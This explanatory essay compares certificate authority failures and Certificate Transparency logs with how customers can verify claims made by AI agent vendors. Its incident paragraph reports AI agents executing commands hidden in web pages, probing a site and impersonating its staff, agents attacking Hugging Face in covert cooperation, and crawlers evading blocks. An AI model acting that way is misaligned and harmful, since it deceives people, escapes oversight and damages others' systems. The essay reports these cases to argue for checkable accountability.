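# What certificate authority failures teach about verifiable trust in AI agent vendors

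## What are customers of certificate authorities and AI agent vendors asked to take on trust?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs digital certificates, which are files that link a cryptographic key to the website it belongs to. Browsers use these certificates to tell a bank's server from an impostor's. For years nobody outside an authority could see everything it had signed, so browser makers and their users relied largely on its reputation and promises. When a series of failures discredited this arrangement, browser makers responded with public logs of certificates and began to remove authorities that broke the rules.

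Companies that sell AI agents are now in roughly the same position as certificate authorities before those reforms. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, with limited human direction. The customer usually sees a result and relies on the company's account of how the agent produced it. How far the certificate reforms could apply to AI agents depends on what each group has to take on trust. The browser's case is easier to describe because its rules are public.

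### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

Suppose someone types in the address of a bank. The bank's server has two mathematically linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to anyone who connects. A browser can use the public key to confirm that the other party holds the matching private key, but it can't tell from the key whether that party is the bank. Someone else on the same café network could intercept the connection and send a public key from their own pair.

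Certificates close this gap using hashes and signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called the file's hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. With the functions now in use, nobody has a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct a second file with the same hash.

To make a digital signature, the signer hashes a document and runs the hash through an algorithm together with the private key. *Digital signatures*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, describes how anyone with the public key can recover the expected hash from the signature and compare it with a fresh hash of the document. A match means that the key's holder signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which Chen, Moody and colleagues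 (2023) call non-repudiation in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*.

Under the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, a certificate is a signed document that binds a public key to an identity, in the simplest case a domain name. Before signing, the authority has to check that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a change to the site that only its controller could make.

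When the browser connects, the server sends its certificate. The browser compares the domain name in it with the address the visitor typed, checks that the current date falls within the certificate's validity period, and verifies the authority's signature. The server must also use its private key to sign data new to this connection, because certificates are public and an impostor could copy one. If all the checks pass, the page loads over an encrypted connection.

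To check the authority's signature, the browser needs the authority's public key, which also comes in a certificate. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, signs a site's certificate with the key of an intermediate such as YR1. It signs YR1's certificate with the key of Root YR, and Root YR's certificate with the key of an older root, ISRG Root X1. The server sends the intermediate certificates along with its own, so the browser can verify each signature without fetching anything. Root YR needs the older root's signature because Let's Encrypt generated Root YR only in September 2025 and says it is not yet on browsers' lists of accepted roots, while ISRG Root X1 dates from 2015. Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline and uses intermediates for daily signing, so an intruder on the signing machines would not get a root key.

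The chain ends at a root certificate, which carries only its own signature, and that signature proves nothing about the owner. The browser accepts the certificate because it appears in the root store, the list of certificate authorities that a browser or operating system accepts. Each maker of such a list runs a root program, the team and rules by which it admits, supervises and removes authorities. The *Chrome Root Program Policy* (2026), for example, limits how many root certificates one owner may have in Chrome's store. So the mathematical checks end in a company's decision about which organisations to accept, and very few visitors have ever looked at the list.

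That decision matters because any authority in the store can issue a certificate for any domain. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* identifies three assumptions behind the original design: that authorities would not issue certificates fraudulently, that browsers would honour revocation (an authority's withdrawal of a certificate before it expires), and that the list of roots would stay stable. The design had no public log, and browsers treated revocation as advisory.

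A relying party is whoever acts on a claim without having made it. On the web that is the visitor, and in the market for agents it is first of all the vendor's customer. Relying on a signature is checkable trust, which is reliance on a specific claim that someone other than the claimant can test and find false. But in the original design, neither the visitor nor the browser, which checks as the visitor's delegate, could test whether the authority had really confirmed who controlled the domain before signing. For that, both depended on reputational trust, which is reliance on a party's name, record or promises without a test that the relying party or its delegate can run.

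### Who pays the authority, and who bears the risk

A website's owner, not its visitors, chooses the certificate authority and pays any fee for the certificate. Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015, but the owner still makes the choice. Visitors have no contract with the authority and rarely know its name. If any authority that browsers trust issues a certificate for a bank's domain to a thief, visitors may type their passwords into the thief's page, even if the bank bought its own certificate from a careful authority. Gmail users in Iran were exposed in this way in 2011, after a breach at the Dutch authority DigiNotar.

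The liability rules of the CA/Browser Forum do little to correct this. An authority gives a warranty to everyone who reasonably relies on a valid certificate, but on the domain name it warrants only that it had a procedure for checking the applicant's right to the name, followed it and described it accurately. If the authority kept to the rules, it may disclaim liability for losses beyond those it accepts in its published practice statement. If it broke them, it may still seek to limit what it owes to site owners and visitors "by any appropriate means", as long as the limits are in the practice statement, though a court might not uphold them.

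Visitors have the most to lose from a bad certificate but the weakest claim on the authority that issued it. Browser makers get much better terms. An authority must indemnify them for losses related to its certificates, unless it is a government body or the browser's own software caused the loss by misreporting a certificate's status. Browser makers can also drop an authority from their list of trusted authorities.

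### What an agent vendor asks its customers to believe

An agent vendor is the company that supplies an AI agent, whether or not it trained the underlying model. Most vendors did not train the model they use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all run on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. HubSpot, a business software company, sells agents under the name Breeze that run only on OpenAI's models, so its customers rely on both HubSpot and OpenAI. This arrangement is a little like a certificate chain, but without the signatures that connect each certificate to the next.

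To be included in the Index, a product had to work with little oversight and handle open-ended instructions. It also had to have write access to a computer and be able to make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software, such as a search or a file edit) without help. Twelve of the 30 products are chat products, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five, including Perplexity's Comet, operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 automate work inside companies.

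Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information about each agent from public material and from correspondence with the companies, only a few of which sent substantive comments. They ran no tests, so the Index measures disclosure. It is a good guide to the information available to customers but a poor guide to how safe an agent is. A blank means that the researchers found nothing public, though the vendor may have done the work without disclosing it. The Index covers information up to 31 December 2025, so it omits products and disclosures from the past eleven months.

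An agent's customer has more leverage than a website's visitor because the customer pays the vendor directly and can switch to another. But the websites that agents visit and the people who receive agents' messages also rely on agents, without paying anyone. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave that disclosure to the business that deploys the agent.

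What vendors ask customers to believe comes down mostly to five claims. The counts in the table are those of Staufer and colleagues.

| The vendor's claim | What a customer has to go on | Disclosure among the 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| This model and this software handled the request | A name on the product page or in a menu; sometimes a model card | 7 publish the agent's framework as open source; 23 are fully closed |
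| We handle data as promised | Contract terms, a privacy policy, reports or certificates under standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | 5 document no compliance standard |
| The agent did these things and no others | A trace or log written by the vendor's own software | 10 give detailed action traces; 6 show summarised reasoning without them; 12 have no usage monitoring, or only notices about rate limits |
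| We tested the agent and built in safeguards | A system card or a general safety framework; occasionally an outside tester's findings | 4 have a system card of their own; 25 disclose no internal safety results; 23 have no information on third-party testing |
| These are the incidents that occurred | Vendor notices, security researchers' reports, accounts from those affected | 8 have known incidents or reported security concerns; 18 run a bug bounty or a disclosure program for vulnerabilities |

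The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it looks. A model card is a developer's description of a model, including its training data, intended use and test results. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classes it as a disclosure because it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. The paper also distinguishes the trained model from the configured agent, which is the model plus its standing instructions and tools. The same configured agent may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, each of which may carry authority delegated by a person or organisation. A vendor can rewrite the instructions without changing the model. The agent would then behave differently while the name on the product page stayed accurate, so proof of the model's identity would verify only part of the claim. Open source helps customers who run the framework on their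 own machines, but customers of a hosted service cannot see whether the vendor runs the version it published.

A third party has often reviewed how a vendor handles data. SOC 2, for example, is an auditor's report on a service company's controls, and HubSpot lists it for Breeze alongside compliance with European privacy law and American health-data law. Such a report is better than a promise alone, but it covers the company's procedures, much as a certificate authority's warranty does, and cannot show what happened to a particular customer's file on a given day.

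The vendor's software writes the traces of an agent's actions, so a customer who suspects that a trace is incomplete has nothing to compare it with. ChatGPT Agent is the only exception in the Index, and only a partial one. OpenAI signs each request that the agent sends to a website, and the website can verify the signature with a public key that OpenAI publishes. The signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not what the customer had asked for or what else the agent did.

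Outsiders can sometimes test a claim about conduct without the vendor's help, because agents leave traces on other people's servers. Perplexity, for example, publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites. Staufer and colleagues recount that the network company Cloudflare reported undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic identities to get around blocks. Whether or not Cloudflare was right, Perplexity's claim was specific enough for an outsider to test, unlike most of the claims in the table.

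Vendors differ most in what they disclose about testing and safeguards. Of the eight safety items in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found public information on all eight for Claude Code, but on only one each for the agents of Moonshot AI and Manus. Across all 30 agents, 135 of 240 safety entries were blank. Blanks are also common among the most autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts 13 agents at frontier levels of autonomy and finds that only four of them disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues found neither a safety evaluation nor third-party testing for Comet, which works with as little supervision as any agent in the Index.

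ChatGPT Agent is one of the more open products. OpenAI's system card, a safety report on the product as a whole, covers compliance with usage policy, resistance to prompts designed to bypass the safeguards, false statements, fairness, cyber capabilities, autonomy and the risk of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. (Staufer and colleagues count four such agent-specific cards in their findings but two in their case study of ChatGPT Agent.) OpenAI used established benchmarks, so an outsider could repeat some of the tests, though only on the version OpenAI is serving at the time. Customers can also check only some of the safeguards. They can see whether the agent asks for approval before a checkout, but not the limits on network access inside OpenAI's virtual computer.

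Customers cannot assume that the companies developing AI models will steadily become more open. These companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Customers learn about incidents from several sources. Outside security researchers found that Comet could execute commands hidden in a web page. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents had probed its site and impersonated its staff during a third-party evaluation, without reaching private data. Vendors also publish some cases themselves, as OpenAI did with its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) followed up in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Customers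 would otherwise have missed these cases, but the reports don't give the total number of incidents. A vendor with no reported incidents may therefore have a safe agent or may not have disclosed the incidents it had.

Visitors to websites had the same difficulty with certificates. If an authority had no known misissuance (signing a certificate that breaks the rules), it might have been careful, or its violations might have gone unnoticed. For a long time, nobody outside could tell which. Browser makers and engineers then found a way to test the claim that an authority had not misissued certificates. For agent vendors, the open question is which of the five claims in the table can also be checked instead of accepted on reputation.

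## How did reputation fail for certificate authorities?

Between March 2011 and March 2015, false certificates for Google's websites came to light under five authorities that major browsers accepted: Comodo, DigiNotar, TURKTRUST, India's National Informatics Centre (NIC) and the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). Google had not requested any of the certificates.

| Authority | What went wrong | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed | What the authority said |
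|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, March 2011 | An attacker ordered nine certificates through a partner's account | Almost none | Comodo | Its own systems and keys were safe, and a state was probably behind the attack |
| DigiNotar, July 2011 | An intruder took over the signing servers and made at least 531 certificates | 9 days; 7 weeks for the certificate used against Gmail users | DigiNotar, then a Gmail user | Nothing in public until the user's warning, then that it had followed all the rules |
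| TURKTRUST, August 2011 | Two customers received intermediates in place of ordinary certificates | 16 months | Google's Chrome browser | It had made a mistake, and nobody had used the result dishonestly |
| NIC, June 2014 | Someone compromised its process for issuing certificates | At least a week | Google | There were four false certificates |
| CNNIC, March 2015 | A customer put an intermediate on a machine that intercepts traffic | Days at most | Google | The customer was running a laboratory test |

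Comodo handled its failure better than the others. It let partner companies order certificates through its system, and on 15 March 2011 an attacker got into one partner's account and ordered nine. These covered Google's mail service, the login pages of Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft, and the site where Firefox users download add-ons. An internal check caught the orders, and Comodo revoked the certificates and alerted the browser makers. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the attacker definitely received one of the nine and may have received more.

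Even so, the public heard nothing for a week. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, kept quiet until it had shipped a fix on 22 March because it feared that attackers would block its updates if they knew about the fix in advance. Three days later, Mozilla's follow-up, *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), called this silence "the wrong decision".

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates, issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and supplied certificates for Dutch government services such as vehicle registration. Its signing servers were in a room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a double set of doors, but the intruder came in over the network.

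*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the Dutch security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the intruder's route through DigiNotar's systems. The intruder entered the public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved through the office network and reached the signing servers on 1 July. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists the weaknesses that made this easy. The web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection. All the signing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

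The intruder controlled the servers, but signing a certificate also required a private key that DigiNotar kept in separate hardware. The hardware signed only after an employee had activated the key with a smartcard. For most of the keys, DigiNotar had no record of when employees had done this. The intruder first tried to make a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The names on them included Google, Facebook, Skype, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and Mossad.

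DigiNotar had a daily check that compared the certificates on its servers with its office records, but it had not been working. When the check ran again on 19 July, staff saw certificates that nobody had ordered. They revoked 128 at once and another 204 over the next eight days. An outside security firm delivered a report, and by the end of July DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com. Prins noted that this certificate's serial number did not appear in the signing system's records, so a search of those records could not have found it.

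On 28 July DigiNotar found that someone in Iran had tested one of the false certificates, and it still made no public announcement. On 4 August, large-scale interception of Google users' traffic in Iran began. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers most likely flooded the servers that translate site names into network addresses with forged answers. People who typed Google's address then reached the attackers' machine, which presented the false certificate, and most browsers showed no warning. The attackers could read mail, capture passwords and copy the cookies that keep a user logged in. With access to someone's mail, they could also reset that person's passwords on Facebook or Twitter. Fox-IT did not have the Google data that might have shown how much of this they did.

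Investigators could estimate the size of the attack only because many browsers check with an authority's server that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server logged such checks on the Google certificate from 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the addresses outside Iran that Fox-IT sampled belonged to relays that hide a user's location. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers didn't make these checks.

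Fox-IT's findings also weaken Comodo's argument that its attacker was a state. Comodo had reasoned that only someone who controlled the internet's naming servers could use such certificates, but an attacker can forge those servers' answers without controlling them. There is better evidence for a link to Iran. Fox-IT traced several of the intruder's connections there, and the intruder left the same signature text at Comodo and DigiNotar.

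The interception ended because Google had built into Chrome a list of the keys that its own sites may use, a technique called public-key pinning. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome would not open the site. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, almost six weeks after it discovered the break-in.

DigiNotar's owner, VASCO, then maintained in *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011) that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules, that an outside audit in July had found that every false certificate had been revoked, and that the attack had left the Dutch government business "completely unaffected". Within a week, Fox-IT reported that the intruder had held administrator rights on the server that issued government certificates. Fox-IT found no proof of false government certificates. But DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers the intruder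 controlled, and some of the logs had been tampered with, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues refused to treat a clean log as evidence that nothing had happened. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

### TURKTRUST, NIC and CNNIC

The holder of an intermediate certificate can sign certificates for any website, unless someone has limited it. TURKTRUST, a Turkish authority, issued two by accident. In *Turktrust SubCA abuse and MITM'ing* (2013), a thread that Schultze opened on a Mozilla mailing list, TURKTRUST's Mert Özarar explained that staff had created two templates for intermediates on a test system and copied them to the live system by mistake. On 8 August 2011, the live system used them for two customers who had ordered ordinary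 website certificates. Two days later, another order failed because a template was missing. Staff replaced the whole set of templates, which fixed the fault, but they didn't notice the two certificates already issued.

One customer asked TURKTRUST to revoke its certificate before using it. The other, a public body in Ankara called EGO, used its certificate on a mail server. On 6 December 2012, EGO moved the certificate to a firewall set up to inspect encrypted traffic, and the firewall began generating certificates, including one for Google. Dark Reading's *Phony Google Digital Certificate Blocked By Browser Vendors* reports that Chrome detected and blocked the Google certificate on Christmas Eve.

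TURKTRUST's Özarar argued that the data did not point to dishonest use, and mentioned that the logs of the company's revocation service contained no anomaly. But The Next Web (2013) reported that Microsoft said it knew of active attacks. The logs are weak evidence because the false Google certificate, which another participant in the thread posted, contained no address where a browser could check its status. TURKTRUST's logs would probably have looked normal however often the firewall used the certificate. EGO may well have meant only to monitor its own network, but its firewall was still impersonating Google to the people behind it, under TURKTRUST's authority.

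NIC held intermediate certificates under the Indian government's Controller of Certifying Authorities, whose root was in Microsoft's store but not in Mozilla's. Google learned of false certificates for its domains on 2 July 2014, and the Controller revoked NIC's intermediates the next day. On 8 July the Controller reported that its investigation had found that an attacker compromised NIC's process and that there were four false certificates, the first from 25 June. Google already knew of others that were not among the four, so it could tell that the official count was wrong, but not what the right count was. *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Google, 2014) therefore treats the extent of the breach as unknown.

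CNNIC gave a customer, MCS Holdings of Cairo, an intermediate certificate on the understanding that MCS would sign only for domains it had registered. MCS put the certificate on a proxy server that intercepts encrypted traffic, according to eWeek's *Google Blocks Bogus Digital Certificates for Several Web Domain*. Google noticed on 20 March 2015. CNNIC (2015) answered that it had issued no certificate for an attack and that MCS had used the intermediate only for tests inside a protected laboratory. That may be true, but it doesn't excuse CNNIC, because only MCS's promise had kept the intermediate from being used for any site. Google decided on 1 April to stop accepting CNNIC's certificates, and CNNIC called the decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" in its *Declaration* (2015).

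### Unlimited power and little outside view

In all five cases, the damage was possible because any accepted authority can vouch for any domain. More organisations held this power than browsers' root stores listed. EGO, MCS and Comodo's partner were not in any root store, yet each could obtain or make a certificate that browsers would accept.

Browser makers could have limited each authority to certain domains. After the NIC affair, Google announced that Chrome would accept the Indian root only for seven domains and their subdomains, including gov.in and bankofindia.co.in. Mozilla considered restricting a new TURKTRUST root to addresses ending in .tr and .ir. With limits like these, browsers would have rejected the false certificates for Google's domains. The limits would have done little about Comodo, which served customers in many countries, and would not have protected a Dutch website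 whose name an intruder had put on a DigiNotar certificate.

The other common weakness was that outsiders could not see what an authority had signed. Comodo was a partial exception, because its own check worked and it told the browser makers the next day. The other four cases came to light, or came fully to light, through Google or its browser. Google was unusual in owning both heavily attacked websites and a browser that knew which keys those sites should use, a technique called pinning. A bank had no such browser. Langley (2015), a security engineer at Google, wrote in his post on CNNIC that false certificates for other sites probably existed and that pinning would not have stopped them. Google's name appears in all of these cases partly because attackers wanted Gmail, and partly because false certificates for less well-protected sites were less likely to be caught.

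DigiNotar also could not identify every certificate it had signed, because the intruder controlled the records. By the time of the NIC case, Google was already working on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs kept outside the authorities, and it cited the case as a reason for the system.

### Why revocation did not repair the damage

An authority can revoke a certificate by adding it to a published list or by running a server that browsers can query for a certificate's status. Both methods work only if the authority knows the certificate exists and the browser receives the revocation information. During these years, one or both of these conditions often went unmet, and visitors saw nothing unusual.

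At DigiNotar the first assumption failed. Its server returned "good" for 654,313 requests about the false Google certificate. The server was working as designed. Under the standard of the time, it reported only whether the authority had revoked a certificate, so the normal response for a serial number missing from the authority's records was "good". DigiNotar could have changed the server in July to return "revoked" for every certificate missing from its records, but it did so only on 1 September 2011, on Fox-IT's advice. The change immediately cut off the remaining false certificates, including any that nobody had found.

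Comodo knew exactly which certificates to revoke and revoked them promptly, but Firefox could still accept them. An attacker who can redirect a visitor's traffic can often also block the browser's request for a certificate's status, and by default Firefox accepted a certificate if it got no answer. Mozilla considered advising users to turn on the setting that required an answer, but feared that this would break a significant part of the legitimate web. Instead, it built a block on the false certificates' serial numbers into Firefox itself.

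The false Google certificate from EGO's firewall contained no address where a browser could check whether it had been revoked. In the Indian case, the Controller revoked NIC's intermediates within a day, but Google still sent Chrome users its own list of blocked certificates so that they would not have to rely on the revocation. It did the same in the CNNIC case. In each of the five cases, users got dependable protection when a browser maker changed its own software. Those changes protected only people who installed the update, and only against certificates that somebody had already discovered.

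### What the auditors missed

Authorities had to pass audits to stay in root stores, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. DigiNotar's certificate of compliance with European standards was dated 1 November 2010. In an earlier opinion, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had stated that DigiNotar "maintained effective controls" over protecting its keys. Schultze quoted that opinion on Mozilla's mailing list in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* (2011) and asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting the firm's work. Kathleen Wilson, who kept Mozilla's list of authorities, did not yet have an answer.

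The discussion that followed showed how little outsiders could learn from an audit. One participant suggested that either the standard allowed serious flaws, DigiNotar had hidden things from its auditors, or the auditors had done poor work. Nobody in the discussion could tell which was right, because the public part of an audit was a short, standard statement. Another suspected that auditors looked only deep enough to appear thorough because they wanted to be hired again, and proposed suspending any auditor whose client was later compromised. A former auditor replied, in effect, that an audit only lowers risk, while browser makers were treating it as a guarantee.

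DigiNotar is weaker evidence against audits than it first appears, because the auditors signed off more than seven months before the break-in and conditions may have changed by then. Still, flaws such as the shared Windows domain look like the kind that build up over years. TURKTRUST is a clearer test. It passed a KPMG audit in November 2011, three months after it had issued the two bad intermediate certificates. TURKTRUST had corrected its templates by then, so an auditor who examined the current procedures would have found them in order. The two certificates were still in circulation, but to find them KPMG would have had to go through the certificates TURKTRUST had signed.

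Auditors didn't always miss the fault. The former auditor on Mozilla's list recalled an earlier failure at Comodo in which the audit report had clearly described the weakness and nobody had acted on it. Auditors had a reason to be lenient because the companies they audited paid them, but none of these cases proves that this changed a verdict. The cases more firmly support a simpler complaint, that audits examined procedures at intervals and the people who depended on the results could not inspect the auditors' work.

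### What reputation did achieve

Most authorities did not fail in this way, as far as anyone knows. In *CA Leak Highlights Weakness in Net Security, Again*, Lemos (2013) counted TURKTRUST as the third such incident in two years, among hundreds of authorities. Many of them presumably took care because their business depended on their reputation.

DigiNotar's loss of reputation was also severe enough to ruin it. The company went bankrupt 23 days after its failure became public. By VASCO's figures, its website certificates had brought in less than €100,000 in the first half of 2011, yet a failure in that small business destroyed the whole company. Any authority that watched this had a strong reason to improve its security.

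DigiNotar also had a reason to keep quiet about a break-in, since it kept its customers as long as the public didn't know. The people in Iran whose mail was at risk had no way to penalize it for the delay. The penalty also depended on how much the web needed the authority. Comodo had so many customers that Mozilla expected its removal to break a significant part of the web, and Comodo stayed in Firefox. Removing DigiNotar was hard on the Netherlands, where government services relied on its certificates. Its remaining government certificates were revoked only on 28 September, more than three weeks after the Dutch state had publicly withdrawn its trust.

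## How does a public log make a certificate authority checkable?

DigiNotar's bankruptcy came too late to protect Gmail users in Iran, who needed someone to spot the false Google certificate soon after DigiNotar's servers signed it. Certificate Transparency (CT) makes such early detection possible. Its public logs are transparency logs, which are append-only records built so that anyone can detect a changed or removed entry.

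Google proposed the system in 2012, and browser makers later made it compulsory in practice. Under the rules in Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome accepts a public authority's certificate issued after 30 April 2018 only if it complies with CT. Safari also rejects certificates without proof of logging, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. Authorities still decide what to sign, but anyone can read a copy of each certificate they sign that these browsers will accept, unless log operators help hide it.

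### From the authority to the domain's owner

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013; RFC 6962) sets out the basic protocol. Suppose a bank orders a new certificate. The authority first checks that the bank controls the domain. The finished certificate should contain signed acknowledgements from the logs, but a log can only acknowledge a certificate it has seen, so the process is circular.

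The authority gets around this by signing a precertificate, a copy of the planned certificate with an extra field that makes browsers reject it. It sends the precertificate to several logs. An improper precertificate counts as misissuance, so an authority can't excuse one by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

Each log checks that the signatures on the precertificate lead back to a root certificate on the log's own list. This keeps out spam and shows which authority is responsible. The log must also store the whole chain of certificates, because an authority might otherwise escape blame by submitting only part of it.

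The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is its signed promise to include the certificate, with the time at which it received it. The deadline for keeping the promise is the maximum merge delay, a fixed period that each log announces. The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the bank. (A server can also send SCTs separately when a browser connects.)

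When a visitor opens the bank's page, the browser verifies the SCTs alongside its ordinary checks. It already has the logs' public keys, so it can do this without making the visitor wait while it contacts a log. For SCTs inside the certificate, Google requires two from different logs if the certificate is valid for up to 180 days, and three if longer. At least two must come from different log operators. If there are too few, Chrome refuses the certificate.

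Meanwhile, the log adds its new entries and publishes a signed tree head, which states how many entries the log has, the time, and a single hash computed from all of them. A monitor reads a log to find entries that should not be there. It downloads the new entries, confirms that they produce the published hash, and searches them for domain names that its clients own. If the bank gets an alert about a certificate it never ordered, it can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, or it can complain to the browser makers.

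A monitor has to read every entry, even if it is watching only one domain. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a log can't prove a search has returned every matching entry, so a monitor that relied on the log's search service could miss one.

Under these rules, Chrome would have rejected the certificates from EGO's firewall and MCS's proxy server if they came without SCTs. If they came with SCTs, they would have been in a public log where Google could find them. The intruder at DigiNotar could still have submitted the false Google certificate to the logs, since anyone may submit one, and browsers would have accepted it. But Google would have had a copy within the merge delay, even though the intruder controlled DigiNotar's own records.

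### Eight certificates in a tree

All this depends on the log's operator not quietly deleting or replacing entries. Anyone could check by downloading the log again and comparing it with an old copy, but that is slow when a log has hundreds of millions of entries. Logs therefore arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a data structure that makes the check very quick.

Take a log with eight certificates, c1 to c8. The log hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12, and does the same with the other pairs. It repeats this one level up, and once more to get a single hash, the root. (This root has nothing to do with an authority's root certificate.)

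```
                      root
                 /            \
            h1234              h5678
           /     \            /     \
        h12      h34       h56      h78
       /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
      h1  h2   h3  h4    h5  h6   h7  h8
      |   |    |   |     |   |    |   |
      c1  c2   c3  c4    c5  c6   c7  c8
```

If someone changes one letter of c3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. The 32-byte root therefore fixes the content and order of all eight certificates. The log signs the root as part of the tree head.

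Now suppose that someone has c3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether c3 is in the log. The log supplies three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, which together make up an inclusion proof. The check takes four steps:

1. Hash c3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, hash them, and compare the result with the signed root.

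If the two match, c3 is in the tree. To fake a proof for a certificate outside the tree, the operator would have to find different data that produced one of the same hashes, which isn't practical. The specification also has the log put a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four certificates. The log now has eight, and its operator says that the first four are unchanged. To check this, the monitor needs only one more hash, h5678. It joins h1234 to h5678, hashes the pair and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four certificates are the same as before and in the same order. If the operator had replaced c2, the left half of the new tree would have a different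 hash and the check would fail.

This is a consistency proof. It is unusually short here because the four old certificates fill exactly half of the new tree. Proving growth from six certificates to eight takes three hashes. A checker can compute the old root from h1234 and h56, and the new root from those two and h78.

An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. For a billion entries, the proof needs at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size needs at most 31 hashes.

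A consistency proof shows only that the old entries are intact, so monitors still have to read the new ones to see what they contain.

### How a log could show different people different trees

These proofs have a gap. They tie an entry to a particular root, but they can't show that everyone has received the same root.

Suppose the operator of the eight-certificate log wants to help an authority hide a false certificate for the bank. It builds two trees with the same first seven entries. The eighth entry is the false certificate in the tree shown to victims and a harmless certificate in the tree shown to monitors. The operator signs both roots. A victim's browser that asked for an inclusion proof would get a valid one, and the monitors would find that their entries produce the root they were given. Both trees are also consistent with every older tree head. Only someone who holds both new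 tree heads can see that the operator signed two different roots for a log of eight entries.

Engineers call it a split view when a log operator shows different trees to two groups of users. Once an operator has done this, it has to keep the groups from ever comparing their trees, because no consistency proof can connect the two later. A dishonest operator could also take a simpler route and sign a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) without ever adding the certificate to any tree. The browser would accept the SCT because it checks the signature and doesn't ask the log for proof that the certificate was added.

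Laurie, Langley and Kasper expected outsiders to catch both tricks promptly. Everyone who used the logs would exchange tree heads, a practice known as gossip, and two conflicting heads signed by the same log would prove that it had misbehaved. In the revised specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling are more cautious. They call gossip an active area of research, leave it undefined, and conclude that for now users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. CT therefore still depends on reputational trust, but it moves some of that trust from the authorities to the log operators and is designed to require several of them to cheat together.

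Requiring several logs is the most established safeguard. Until April 2022, Chrome required one signed certificate timestamp (SCT) from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that certificates issued since then need SCTs from at least two different log operators instead. The security company Hardenize points out that an authority and two log operators could still collude to hide a certificate, and that fewer organisations would be needed if the authority ran one of the logs. A government could also compel operators in its own country, or an attacker could exploit a flaw in software that several logs share.

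Browsers can also audit SCTs by checking later whether logs include the certificates they issued SCTs for. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) dates Chrome's use of SCT auditing to March 2021. This catches an operator who signs an SCT and then leaves the certificate out of the log. It catches a split view only if the auditor compares the certificate with the tree that monitors see, because a browser that asks the log directly may get the version shown to victims. Asking directly also tells the log's operator which site the user has visited. The 2013 specification suggests asking a trusted auditor instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates.

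Browsers do not exchange tree heads directly in the way the system's designers expected. Google does some of this work centrally. Before it adds a log to Chrome, Google tests that the log is append-only and "consistent from every point of view", and it tells operators in its policy to expect further queries afterwards. This is useful, but it relies on one company's tests, and an operator who could recognise Google's queries might show Google a clean tree and a different one to others.

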